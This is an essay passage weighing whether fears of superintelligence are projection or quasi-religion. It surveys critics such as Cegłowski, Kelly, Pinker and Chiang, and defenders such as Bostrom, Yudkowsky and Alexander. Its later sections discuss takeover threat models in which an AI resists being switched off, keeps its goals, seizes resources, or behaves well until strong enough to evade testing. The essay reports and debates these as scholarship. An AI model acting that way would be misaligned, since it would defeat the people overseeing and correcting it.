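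Proudfoot explains belief in digital immortality with terror management theory, which holds that people hold many of their beliefs partly to control their fear of death. Reason's *When Confronting Death Do Atheists Think of God?* describes two studies in which reminders of death made religious believers more religious. Those results concern belief in God, and applying them to people who expect a singularity would first require a similar experiment on that group. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, replying to Proudfoot, thought the psychology might be unnecessary, because even an atheist grows up surrounded by stories of an afterlife. Proudfoot says in a note that her explanation falsifies neither the singularity hypothesis nor religion.

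Some people report having exchanged religious faith for belief in the singularity. In the Guardian essay *God in the Machine*, Meghan O'Gieblyn describes how she left Bible school, lost her faith and then became absorbed in Kurzweil's books. She came to see how much his ideas had in common with her former religion. Testimony like hers is better evidence of a substitute religion than textual parallels are, but it is evidence only about O'Gieblyn and readers like her.

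### Is it faith?

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, ask what supports belief in the singularity rather than what believers want. They argue that people can base belief in a momentous claim about something nobody can see on deductive argument, on direct perception, or on neither. Believing on neither basis is fideism, the view that one ought to believe without evidence or even against it. They find that the arguments for the singularity fail and that nobody has perceived one, so they conclude that believers are fideists. In an expanded version the following year, written with Paul Bello, they made clear that they were not predicting that the singularity would never come.

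But most forecasts rest on neither proof nor perception. The belief that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable is momentous and unseen, and people hold it because of evidence that falls short of proof. If the Bringsjords' standard excludes such evidence, it makes this belief fideistic too. Their weaker categories may allow such evidence, in which case a critic still has to go through Chalmers's premises and say which one is improbable. Vinge similarly thought that pure deduction was of little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for an uncertain future should write down several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

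In 2011, their evidence against the singularity included the observation that a bright toddler used language far better than any machine. That was fair at the time, but nobody would say it now. This change doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is coming, but a belief that gains or loses support as machines improve is not much like fideism.

In 2008, Horgan debated Kurzweil as the token sceptic at a conference called the Singularity Summit, and wrote that the singularity was an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. He stands by this, but says that ChatGPT surprised him and that he no longer finds what he calls the cult funny. To support his doubts, he says there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008. This is too strong, since drugs that release the immune system against tumours have transformed the treatment of several cancers, but it's the right sort of objection because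 anyone can check it.

He now worries more about power. He draws on *More Everything Forever* (2025), in which the science writer and astrophysicist Adam Becker examines superintelligence, immortality and space colonisation as parts of one creed. Becker's subjects are mostly very rich, and he thinks the creed suits them because it makes the growth of their businesses look like a duty to humanity. He shows a clip, for example, in which Jeff Bezos warns that without moving into space we will have to cap population and the energy each person uses. On this account, believers want more of everything, and escaping death is only one of their aims. Half of Becker's book argues that the forecasts are technically implausible, and that argument has to be judged separately.

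In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan put the charge of escapism to Yudkowsky, who replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people, and that this never works. "Never" is too strong, since we rightly discount what a salesman says about his own product. But the reply is sound against critics whose only argument is the likeness to religion, because a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still come true.

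### The wish and the catastrophe

Many people who expect a superintelligence now expect it to be a disaster. In 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that he was working to save everyone and solve all the problems of the world. In 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He still thinks machine intelligence can grow explosively, but he now expects the result to be disastrous. If he had believed in explosive growth only because it supported his earlier hope, we would expect him to have stopped believing in it when he lost that hope.

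Critics answer that religions have always predicted catastrophes as well as paradises. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes six stages that most such predictions share: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention, and a perfected world. Thelot matches each stage to part of the AI story. Job losses are the suffering, a misaligned machine is the threat, and the researcher who makes the machine safe is the saviour. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as expressions of repressed ancient anxieties.

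That conclusion does not follow, as Thelot's own example shows. Thelot illustrates the stages in a secular setting with an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. But asteroids do hit the Earth, and astronomers who track them are not expressing a repressed anxiety. To know whether a warning deserves attention, we have to examine the evidence for the threat itself.

In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School suggests why predicting doom might appeal to a believer. He says some Christians find talk of the end reassuring because it testifies to God's power and they are on God's side. Christian and AI prophecies of doom are also both conditional: some of us will be spared if we repent, or if we align AI with human values. Johnson cites Becker's view that prophets of doom serve the same interests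 as prophets of salvation, since both make the technology look all-powerful. He also mentions a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon promotes its assistant by showing it kill the actor Chris Hemsworth several times.

Johnson's account fits a company that warns of extinction while raising money to build the technology it warns about. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares well, because they want everyone to stop, and their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes no exception for believers. The "if" is also common to nearly all warnings, including those on cigarette packets. A critic can still say that doomsayers enjoy being important or being right, and some of them probably do. But then hope, dread and indifference would all count as signs of projection, and it would be hard to say how a forecaster who wasn't projecting would differ.

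### What religious writers make of it

Several theologians reject the comparison. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, examines the idea that humanity's purpose is to give birth to machines that will fill the universe with intelligence, which he finds in Kurzweil and in the scientist James Lovelock. He admits that it looks remarkably like some modern Christian accounts, in which matter tends to evolve towards spirit, but he considers the similarity only superficial. In Lovelock's version, people have done their job once the machines arrive and may end up as pets, whereas Christian theology gives people a lasting role. First Things' *The Materialists' Rapture* lists other things missing from the singularity, including a God to whom one owes prayer and thanksgiving, and any need for forgiveness. Feuerbach's critics might add that even his theory left out most of what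 believers care about. Stewart doubts that a pious Christian could pray to a projection or find solace in it.

*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, warns that people who turn to AI as an Other greater than themselves risk making a substitute for God. According to the note, they would really be worshipping humanity, which would become enslaved to its own work. Feuerbach said almost exactly this about Christianity. The Vatican can apply the argument to machines alone because it believes on other grounds that God exists. Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can likewise exempt their own belief if they have other grounds for expecting an intelligence explosion.

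Other religious writers see no need to choose between religion and the singularity. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011, updated May 2026) agrees that the singularity is not itself a religion but thinks it is compatible with religious views. Hopkins goes further and proposes that technology might eventually produce a conscious being that deserves to be called God. He starts from the claim that there is no God and accepts Feuerbach's description of God as an ideal made from human qualities.

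## The charge that clever people overrate intelligence

Like Feuerbach's worshippers, the forecasters may have made a god out of the quality they most admire, cleverness. The charge is that they idealise what they are good at, and that intelligence achieves less than they think. We can test the second claim without knowing anything about the forecasters' minds.

### Cats, emus and a desert island

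The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the charge in Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk to web developers in Zagreb. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) summarised the talk. Cegłowski says there is no reason in principle to think human intelligence is near the limit. Several of his arguments are about whether greater intelligence would give a machine control over us.

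Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can study the cat and predict what it will do, but he can't talk it into going in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski expects listeners to object that Hawking was disabled, and answers that an AI would also start without a usable body, as a program on a server that has to talk people into things. He then imagines Einstein, who was able-bodied, with the same cat. Einstein could grab it, but that would be a contest of force, in which the cat might do well. Cegłowski's last example is from the 1930s, when Australia sent soldiers with machine guns against emus that were damaging farmers' crops, and the emus scattered and won.

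These jokes show that a more intelligent creature can fail to get its way on a particular occasion, but they don't show much about control in the long run. Hawking could have asked someone else to put the cat in the carrier, and he achieved a great deal by communicating with people through a machine. An AI on a server would have to act the same way. People can understand requests and accept payment, so they are much easier to direct than cats. Humans also decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed. The emus beat a handful of soldiers who had two machine guns between them in 1932, but bounty hunters killed tens of thousands of emus two years later. The emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island had already died out after Europeans settled there.

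Cegłowski makes a better argument using *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy of the 1960s about a group of castaways. One of them is a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts, yet they never manage to build a boat. Cegłowski says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make chips again. He concludes that much of what we call intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation, and that forecasters wrongly credit it to individual minds.

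Bostrom lists six skills that a machine would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski thinks some believers in Silicon Valley treat the list as a guide to their own conduct. He compares them to children in a tent who cast their own shadows on the canvas with a torch and take them for a monster. This is the projection charge in its plainest form, but his evidence for it is a few anecdotes, chiefly about Sam Altman. Some of the behavior he describes is also imitation, because people read about an imaginary machine and then copy it. Projection would require them to have imagined the machine in their own image.

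### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems that in fact need experiments and time. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he accepts that a machine more intelligent than us may well exist by 2045, but says that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly criticizes a scenario from the Singularity Institute in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours it works out how to design proteins that fold as it wants. It orders the proteins from laboratories by email and has a working nanomachine two days later. Kelly says this confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing papers, because they don't contain enough data. Someone has to do more experiments, and cells grow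 at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. A computer can run a simulated cell very fast, but researchers have to check the simulation against real cells, which also takes time.

Suppose a medical project takes ten years, six of them spent thinking and four waiting for results. A machine that thinks a million times faster reduces the six years to about three minutes, but the project still takes four years. Research is then two and a half times faster, which is very useful but far less than a million. Kelly's argument is consistent with such gains, and he expects AI to speed up science. A defender can reply that a better thinker would also need fewer experiments, because it would choose more informative ones and learn more from each result. How much this could shorten the four years depends on the problem.

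The protein example has since become a partial test. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory work that could take months or years for each protein. Computation replaced a great many experiments. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, so it depended on that slow work. It also did not lead to nanomachines within days, as the example had imagined. Kelly was right that experiments had to supply the data, but the existing data contained more answers than he allowed for.

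Thinkism is a serious problem for Kurzweil's hope of reaching immortality within his lifetime, because medicines have to work in living bodies. It is less of a problem for Good's inference, because an AI researcher experiments on software. Those experiments also take time and need expensive computers, but they don't require waiting for a person to grow old.

### How intelligence became a claim to rule

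Cegłowski and Kelly write as though overrating intelligence were a weakness of programmers. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020), a philosopher at Cambridge, finds that the habit is much older. He examines what people have used the concept of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is, and concludes that they have often used it to justify power.

Aristotle argued that people with more reason were natural masters and people without it natural slaves, and he placed men above women and humans above animals. Later, Christian Europe valued piety more than intellect and justified its rulers by God's will or by descent. Cave thinks the argument from intellect returned in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and colonial powers wanted to justify conquest. Europeans took their better weapons and machines as proof of better minds, and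 used this supposed superiority to justify taking other people's land.

In the nineteenth century, scholars looked for measurements to support ranking people by intelligence. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that mental ability was inherited and determined success. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a test to find children who needed special education. American psychologists in the eugenics movement used it to rank everybody. Lewis Terman at Stanford revised the test in 1916 and predicted that research would discover "enormously significant racial differences" in general intelligence. The US Army tested 1.75 million recruits during the First World War. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank Europeans by race, with "Nordic" people at the top, and then created the first SAT, the American test for university applicants.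 He later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless.

This history explains why "more intelligent" can sound like "fit to be in charge". Cave suggests that it also explains why superintelligence frightens people, and why the loudest warnings seem to come from rich white men. A group that has justified its position by its intelligence could lose both the position and the justification to a more intelligent machine. Cave's hypothesis concerns who is afraid, and he takes no position on whether general intelligence is real and measurable.

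Aristotle's claim also differs from the forecast because it is about who *ought* to rule. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe what a machine *could* do to us, and neither thinks it would have any right to do it. Someone who denies that intelligence gives anyone a right to rule can still see that humans decide the fate of gorillas, and worry that a machine could decide ours.

In 2014, Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence". Cave's better point against the forecasters is that this is false unless intelligence includes every human talent. Galton himself thought achievement also required zeal and hard work, and the psychologist Ian Deary says intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom or leadership. So a machine that surpassed us only at the things tests measure might lack some of what built civilisation. Even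 so, hard work is the easiest of these qualities for a machine to supply, since it doesn't get tired or bored, and a machine without wisdom could still do a lot of harm.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, connect this history to the AI companies. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, gives their thesis that the ideals behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from Anglo-American eugenics. Wilson's *Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences* describes eugenic thinking as sorting people by the desirable or undesirable traits they are likely to pass on. In Jaiswal's summary of the argument (*The TESCREAL Bundle*, 2025), a first wave of eugenics descended from Galton and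 tried to control who had children, and a later second wave looked to biotechnology.

Some of the connections to eugenics and IQ research are real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. In 2023, Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in the language model GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement in which 52 academics defended mainstream IQ research during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book that made claims about racial gaps in IQ.

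But it is hard to say what this genealogy implies about machines. Galton also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, partly for his work on heredity, and medical researchers now use them without becoming eugenicists. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label tells us anything about the people it is supposed to describe. The genealogy is a good reason to watch for contempt towards people with low test scores, and to ask whose idea of a better human the companies have in mind. But Good's inference ranks machines by their ability to design machines, so it does not depend on anyone having ranked people.

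In a more recent criticism, the essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Cork, argues that company leaders warn of a catastrophe so that they can present themselves as the only people able to prevent it. He argues that the warnings also attract investment and draw attention away from present harms, such as software that sets the pace of warehouse workers. He traces the idea of intelligence as something to measure and rank back to Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their behaviour alone. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then lost to an alliance of staff and Microsoft, the company's main investor, which O'Sullivan takes as evidence that profit mattered more than saving humanity.

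This may well be right about the companies, but it isn't quite a charge of projection, since someone can use a forecast to raise money without believing it. Good and Vinge had no AI company to finance when they made their forecasts. O'Sullivan himself says his case for democratic control of AI doesn't depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

### Does more intelligence stop helping?

The claim that intelligence achieves little is easier to test on people than on machines. François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, made this claim in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the passage in which he says the link between IQ and achievement breaks down above a certain level. IQ tests set the average at 100, and about one person in 44 scores above 130. Chollet says there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely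 to have a great impact in their field than someone with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had 124. Chollet asks how many of the roughly 50,000 people alive with an IQ of 170 or more will solve a problem a tenth as important as Watson's.

The examples prove less than they seem to, because scores in the 120s are so much more common. About 7 per cent of people score between 120 and 130, which is more than 500 million people worldwide, or some ten thousand for each of Chollet's 50,000. Even if a person at 170 were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery as a person in the 120s, people in the 120s would still make ten times as many. To find out whether the extra points help, we have to compare *rates* of achievement at different levels.

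The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, lets researchers compare very able children with one another. Such children all get nearly full marks on tests for their own age, so Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which is meant for people about to enter university. Their scores varied widely, and researchers then followed the children into middle age.

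In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 participants from the top 1 per cent of ability, whom the study had tracked for more than 25 years. They measured achievement by patents and scientific publications. Higher scorers might do better only because they get into better degree programmes, so the researchers compared people whose highest degree was at the same level (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, the share with at least one patent or publication rose with the maths score at 13. The top 1 per cent begins at an IQ of about 135, so if ability stopped mattering at 130, the scores should have made no difference within this sample.

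This counts heavily against the claim that there is no evidence. The study used a descendant of Brigham's SAT, so a test with an ugly history can still predict something. But the study followed American children who were good at tests, and the highest scorers may have received more encouragement and better teaching. An earlier paper by the same researchers, with 2,409 participants, found that the balance of abilities also mattered. People stronger in maths tended towards science and technology, and people stronger in language towards the humanities and writing. Interest and persistence presumably matter too. Earning a patent is also very different from gaining control over other people.

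Chollet also makes a broader claim, which the study doesn't address. He says that if intelligence determined success, people with extreme IQs would "take over the world", and they haven't. The most powerful people are rarely the best at mathematics. Within the human range, then, extra ability makes some kinds of intellectual achievement more likely but doesn't bring a proportional increase in power.

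### People compared with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. His main reply relies on his view that even Einstein and a village idiot have nearly the same brain, so we can learn little from differences between people about what a very different mind could do.

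Yudkowsky also argues from genetics that Einstein can't have had a complex mental mechanism that other people lack. Suppose such a mechanism needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to assemble the mechanism. Complicated adaptations therefore end up in nearly everyone, and people differ mostly in the details. Yudkowsky adds that the best chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate ever would. A critic who argues from the limits of clever people has to explain why the same argument doesn't work for clever chimpanzees.

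His other example is the game of Go. People had built up more knowledge of it over many centuries than any genius could have reinvented alone. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. This refutes any general rule that a single system can't surpass what a civilisation has learned. But Go has a few exact rules, so the program could generate millions of games inside a computer. Nobody has rules like that for a cell or a stock market, and Kelly's objection applies wherever they are missing.

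Critics say the gap between people and chimpanzees depends on culture and population size as well as brains. Our brains have been roughly their present size for well over a hundred thousand years, but for most of that time we were uncommon animals with stone tools. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," Chollet writes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects cases that support this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In one, the explorers Burke and Wills starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. They had seen the local people eat a fern called nardoo, but they didn't prepare it in the way that made it safe. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked the knowledge that the local people had accumulated over generations.

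Vinding makes the same point about technology in *When Machines Improve Machines*, where he says that people make each new tool with an enormous collection of existing ones. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), concluding that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective human systems.

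Yudkowsky doubts that adding more people helps so much. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine badly because speech is a slow way to connect them. A critic might answer that Kasparov needed 62 moves to win and had himself learned from centuries of recorded chess, so the game was partly a contest between two ways of using the same culture.

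The explanation from culture is strong, and it corrects the picture of a lone genius who takes over the world by thinking. But it doesn't explain why chimpanzees, who have had just as long, never built a culture like ours. Something about human brains made our culture possible, so the critics' explanation still depends on intelligence.

A lack of culture and numbers would also hold back a machine much less than it held back a child in the jungle. An AI that learns from human writing starts with a large part of our culture, and a company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of it. Kelly himself, in an answer for Edge, says that the most important thing about AI will be how widespread it becomes, rather than how clever it is. Gilligan's professor was helpless because he had no libraries, factories or colleagues. An AI already has the library, and its copies can be its colleagues,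 but it would still need people to work the factories, at least to begin with, and much of its power would depend on whether they agreed.

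## The charge that hostile machines are given human motives

Greater ability would not in itself give a machine a reason to harm us. Many forecasters nevertheless expect a superintelligence to seize resources and resist attempts to switch it off, and some critics reply that this is merely how people behave. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a short essay for Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

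### Alpha males, elephants and orangutans

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In people, many goals come from natural selection. Our ancestors competed with one another, so we evolved a wish to beat rivals and amass resources along with our ability to reason. Engineers don't have to build that wish into a machine. Pinker expects them to build in safeguards, as they do with table saws, and he asks why a machine would want to disable them.

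In a longer 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker rejects the inference that because people have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, a more intelligent machine would do the same to us. This would follow only if our intelligence had made us do it, and Pinker thinks the cause was our appetites. He also finds it telling that many forecasters never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone. The rest of his argument does not depend on who the forecasters are.

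The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws and does not by itself create a drive to dominate. Even very simple animals have a survival instinct because natural selection produced it. AI never went through natural selection, so it has no such instinct unless someone builds one in. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence, and suggest that if we had evolved from such animals, we might not connect intelligence with conquest.

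This is a good argument about what a machine would want for its own sake, but it doesn't settle what the machine would do. Orangutans are in danger of extinction largely because people clear their forests for timber and palm oil. The people who do this have no particular wish to dominate orangutans.

### Silicon Valley's devil

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the forecasters have modelled the machine on a company. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to turn the Earth's surface into strawberry fields. Musk's machine has no malice and no interest in rank, so it isn't an alpha male. Chiang compares it to a technology start-up, which also pursues a single goal without regard for the consequences and tries to wipe out every competitor. When Uber wanted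 more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang says that billionaires like Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that was their own attitude, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

He thinks the fears are sincere. If they were a trick to distract us from what the companies do, he says, Mark Zuckerberg would be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI.

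Chiang also makes two points about the machines. He finds it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human and yet never step back, as most adults can, to ask whether its plan was a good idea. And he thinks superintelligence is such a vague notion that we could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on incomprehensible theorems. (A later essay, from 2021, is about whether machines could make themselves more intelligent in the first place.)

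The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agrees that the hypothetical machine resembles a corporation, and thinks this is because both are driven towards a single result, regardless of most of what people value. Evolution, markets and elections work the same way, favouring offspring, money and votes. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A superintelligence might likewise know what we value and do nothing about it. If the resemblance has a common cause, it is a reason to take the danger seriously. Alexander compares Chiang's inference to noticing that fusion power plants would resemble stars, declaring that stars are the *real* fusion plants, and concluding that nobody will ever build a fusion plant.

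Chiang never uses the word "projection", but Alexander recognises the idea and objects to it as a psychiatrist. He is reluctant to diagnose projection even in his own patients unless he knows them very well. He describes therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children and decide that she is the one who hates them. The therapists are then shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing the children.

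He then shows how easy the diagnosis is to make by applying it to accepted theories. By the same reasoning, superstar physicists like Einstein would have imagined stars that suck in everything around them because they themselves drew money away from the humanities. Nuclear physicists would have seen chain reactions in matter because they had lived through a chain of events that ran from a discovery about atoms to the destruction of two cities. Watson and Crick would have found two intertwined strands of DNA because they worked closely as a pair. All three theories are true, so being able to tell such a story about a theory is no evidence against it.

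Alexander's last objection is that Chiang has diagnosed the wrong people. The worry came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago, and Chalmers and Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. He compares Chiang to someone who notices that Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming, points to sexual harassment in Hollywood, and concludes that the celebrities are projecting their sins onto the climate. The comparison is fair, but Alexander understates the worry's early ties to Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky's institute moved there in 2005 and soon had money from the investor Peter Thiel.

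Some of Alexander's readers complained that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) also read him that way, and its headline identified predatory capitalism as the destroyer. On that reading, Alexander's reply leaves most of the essay unrefuted, because companies can behave like the imaginary machine whether or not anyone builds it. But Chiang also says that the fears don't reflect a real threat, and his diagnosis can't support that claim. Alexander doesn't answer Chiang's two points about machines, and said in the comments that he would respond when Chiang made an argument about AI itself.

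### How a harmless goal could become dangerous

Defenders had answered both points five years earlier. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants as means to something else. He defends two claims.

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be far more intelligent than we are and want only to calculate the digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Pinker, Zador and LeCun likewise separate intelligence from goals, so the two sides agree on more than they seem to. The thesis also suggests an answer to Chiang's point about stepping back. An agent that asks whether its plan is a good idea has to judge the plan by some standard, and a machine whose only standard is the number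 of strawberries would approve of covering the Earth in strawberry fields.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for nearly all final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The machine that calculates pi can produce more digits with more computers, which require matter and energy. People might switch it off or give it different work, and it would then produce fewer digits. They also occupy a planet full of useful matter. A sufficiently powerful machine could therefore have a reason to get rid of us, although it feels no hatred, fear or ambition.

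The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading. We wouldn't say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but most people do it because failing to would interfere with other things they want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a shorter version of this argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

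A modest goal is not necessarily safe either. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but if using the resources has no downside and no other action would serve its goal better, the machine will keep checking.

Evolution explains why humans value survival for its own sake, but a machine without our history might still have a reason to survive. Pinker's 2019 essay calls this newer argument self-refuting. He says it assumes that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would fail to understand what we meant. He considers balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intent to be part of intelligence, not extras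 that engineers might forget to install.

Pinker is right that such a machine would understand us, but the defenders worry that it wouldn't care, and his own distinction between being smart and wanting something allows for that. His point about testing is better, because a machine with bad goals might well reveal them while it was still weak. But it might also behave well until it was strong, so people who worry about this don't find testing very reassuring.

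### Does it really follow from almost any goal?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He represents her desires by assigning a number to every complete way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes she would like more. He draws the numbers at random, independently of one another and with no bias towards any outcome. Sia values each act at the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the act with the highest value.

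Given any two acts, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. If she can either take over a power station or leave it alone, the odds are even. When she has more options, or can plan several steps ahead, Gallow finds three biases:

- *She favours acts that leave less to chance.* The value of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, and averages tend to be middling. If the numbers come from the same bell curve, an act with four equally likely outcomes has a value that varies only half as much as that of an act with one certain outcome. The certain act is therefore more often the best on the list, and also more often the worst.

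- *She tends to keep her present desires.* Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes tomorrow, and could alter her desires today so that she would be sure to take the first. If she alters them, only one outcome is possible. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of two outcomes she likes better. The best of the three is on the "keep" side two times in three.

- *She favours choices that lead to more choices.* If she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one, the first is her favourite only one time in ten. Nine times in ten she waits.

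None of these is a bias towards resources, and the last isn't even a bias towards staying alive. Gallow supposes that Sia can choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more choices, so other things being equal she is more likely to play.

Gallow also accuses the defenders of projection. Some of them say a superintelligence would seek power because the drawbacks for it would be so small. But what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, so they are assuming they know what the superintelligence wants. He warns against "projecting human desires onto an alien intelligence".

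This seems to me to refute Bostrom's thesis for completely random desires. But such desires are very strange. Sia is as likely to care about the position of a speck of dust as about anything a company would pay for. Real developers train AI to write software, make money or prove theorems, and computers and money help with all of these. The thesis could be false of almost all possible goals and still true of most goals that anyone would build into a machine. Gallow might accept this, since he sets aside the effect of training at the start and ends by asking for empirical work on what future systems will want.

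*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. In many situations, none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, so knowing that power is useful doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. It helps more when the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The argument is therefore less reassuring about the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind than about ordinary software.

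Even the claim that agents would want to keep their goals, which Gallow partly supports, is disputed. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require this. Once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue it. One objection in a LessWrong discussion of the paper is that we are likely to build machines that want to preserve their preferences anyway, partly because people are roughly like that.

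### From wanting power to taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if machines would generally find power useful, that isn't enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone predicting disaster has to show that machines would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every rival.

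Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that for most ways of assigning rewards, the best policy tends to keep options open. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to these four states, shutting down gets the highest reward in only a quarter of cases, so the agent does better by staying on in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents following the best policy would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

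Thorstad accepts the theorem but disputes what it shows about real machines. One of his objections is that "power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales will also seek power in this sense.

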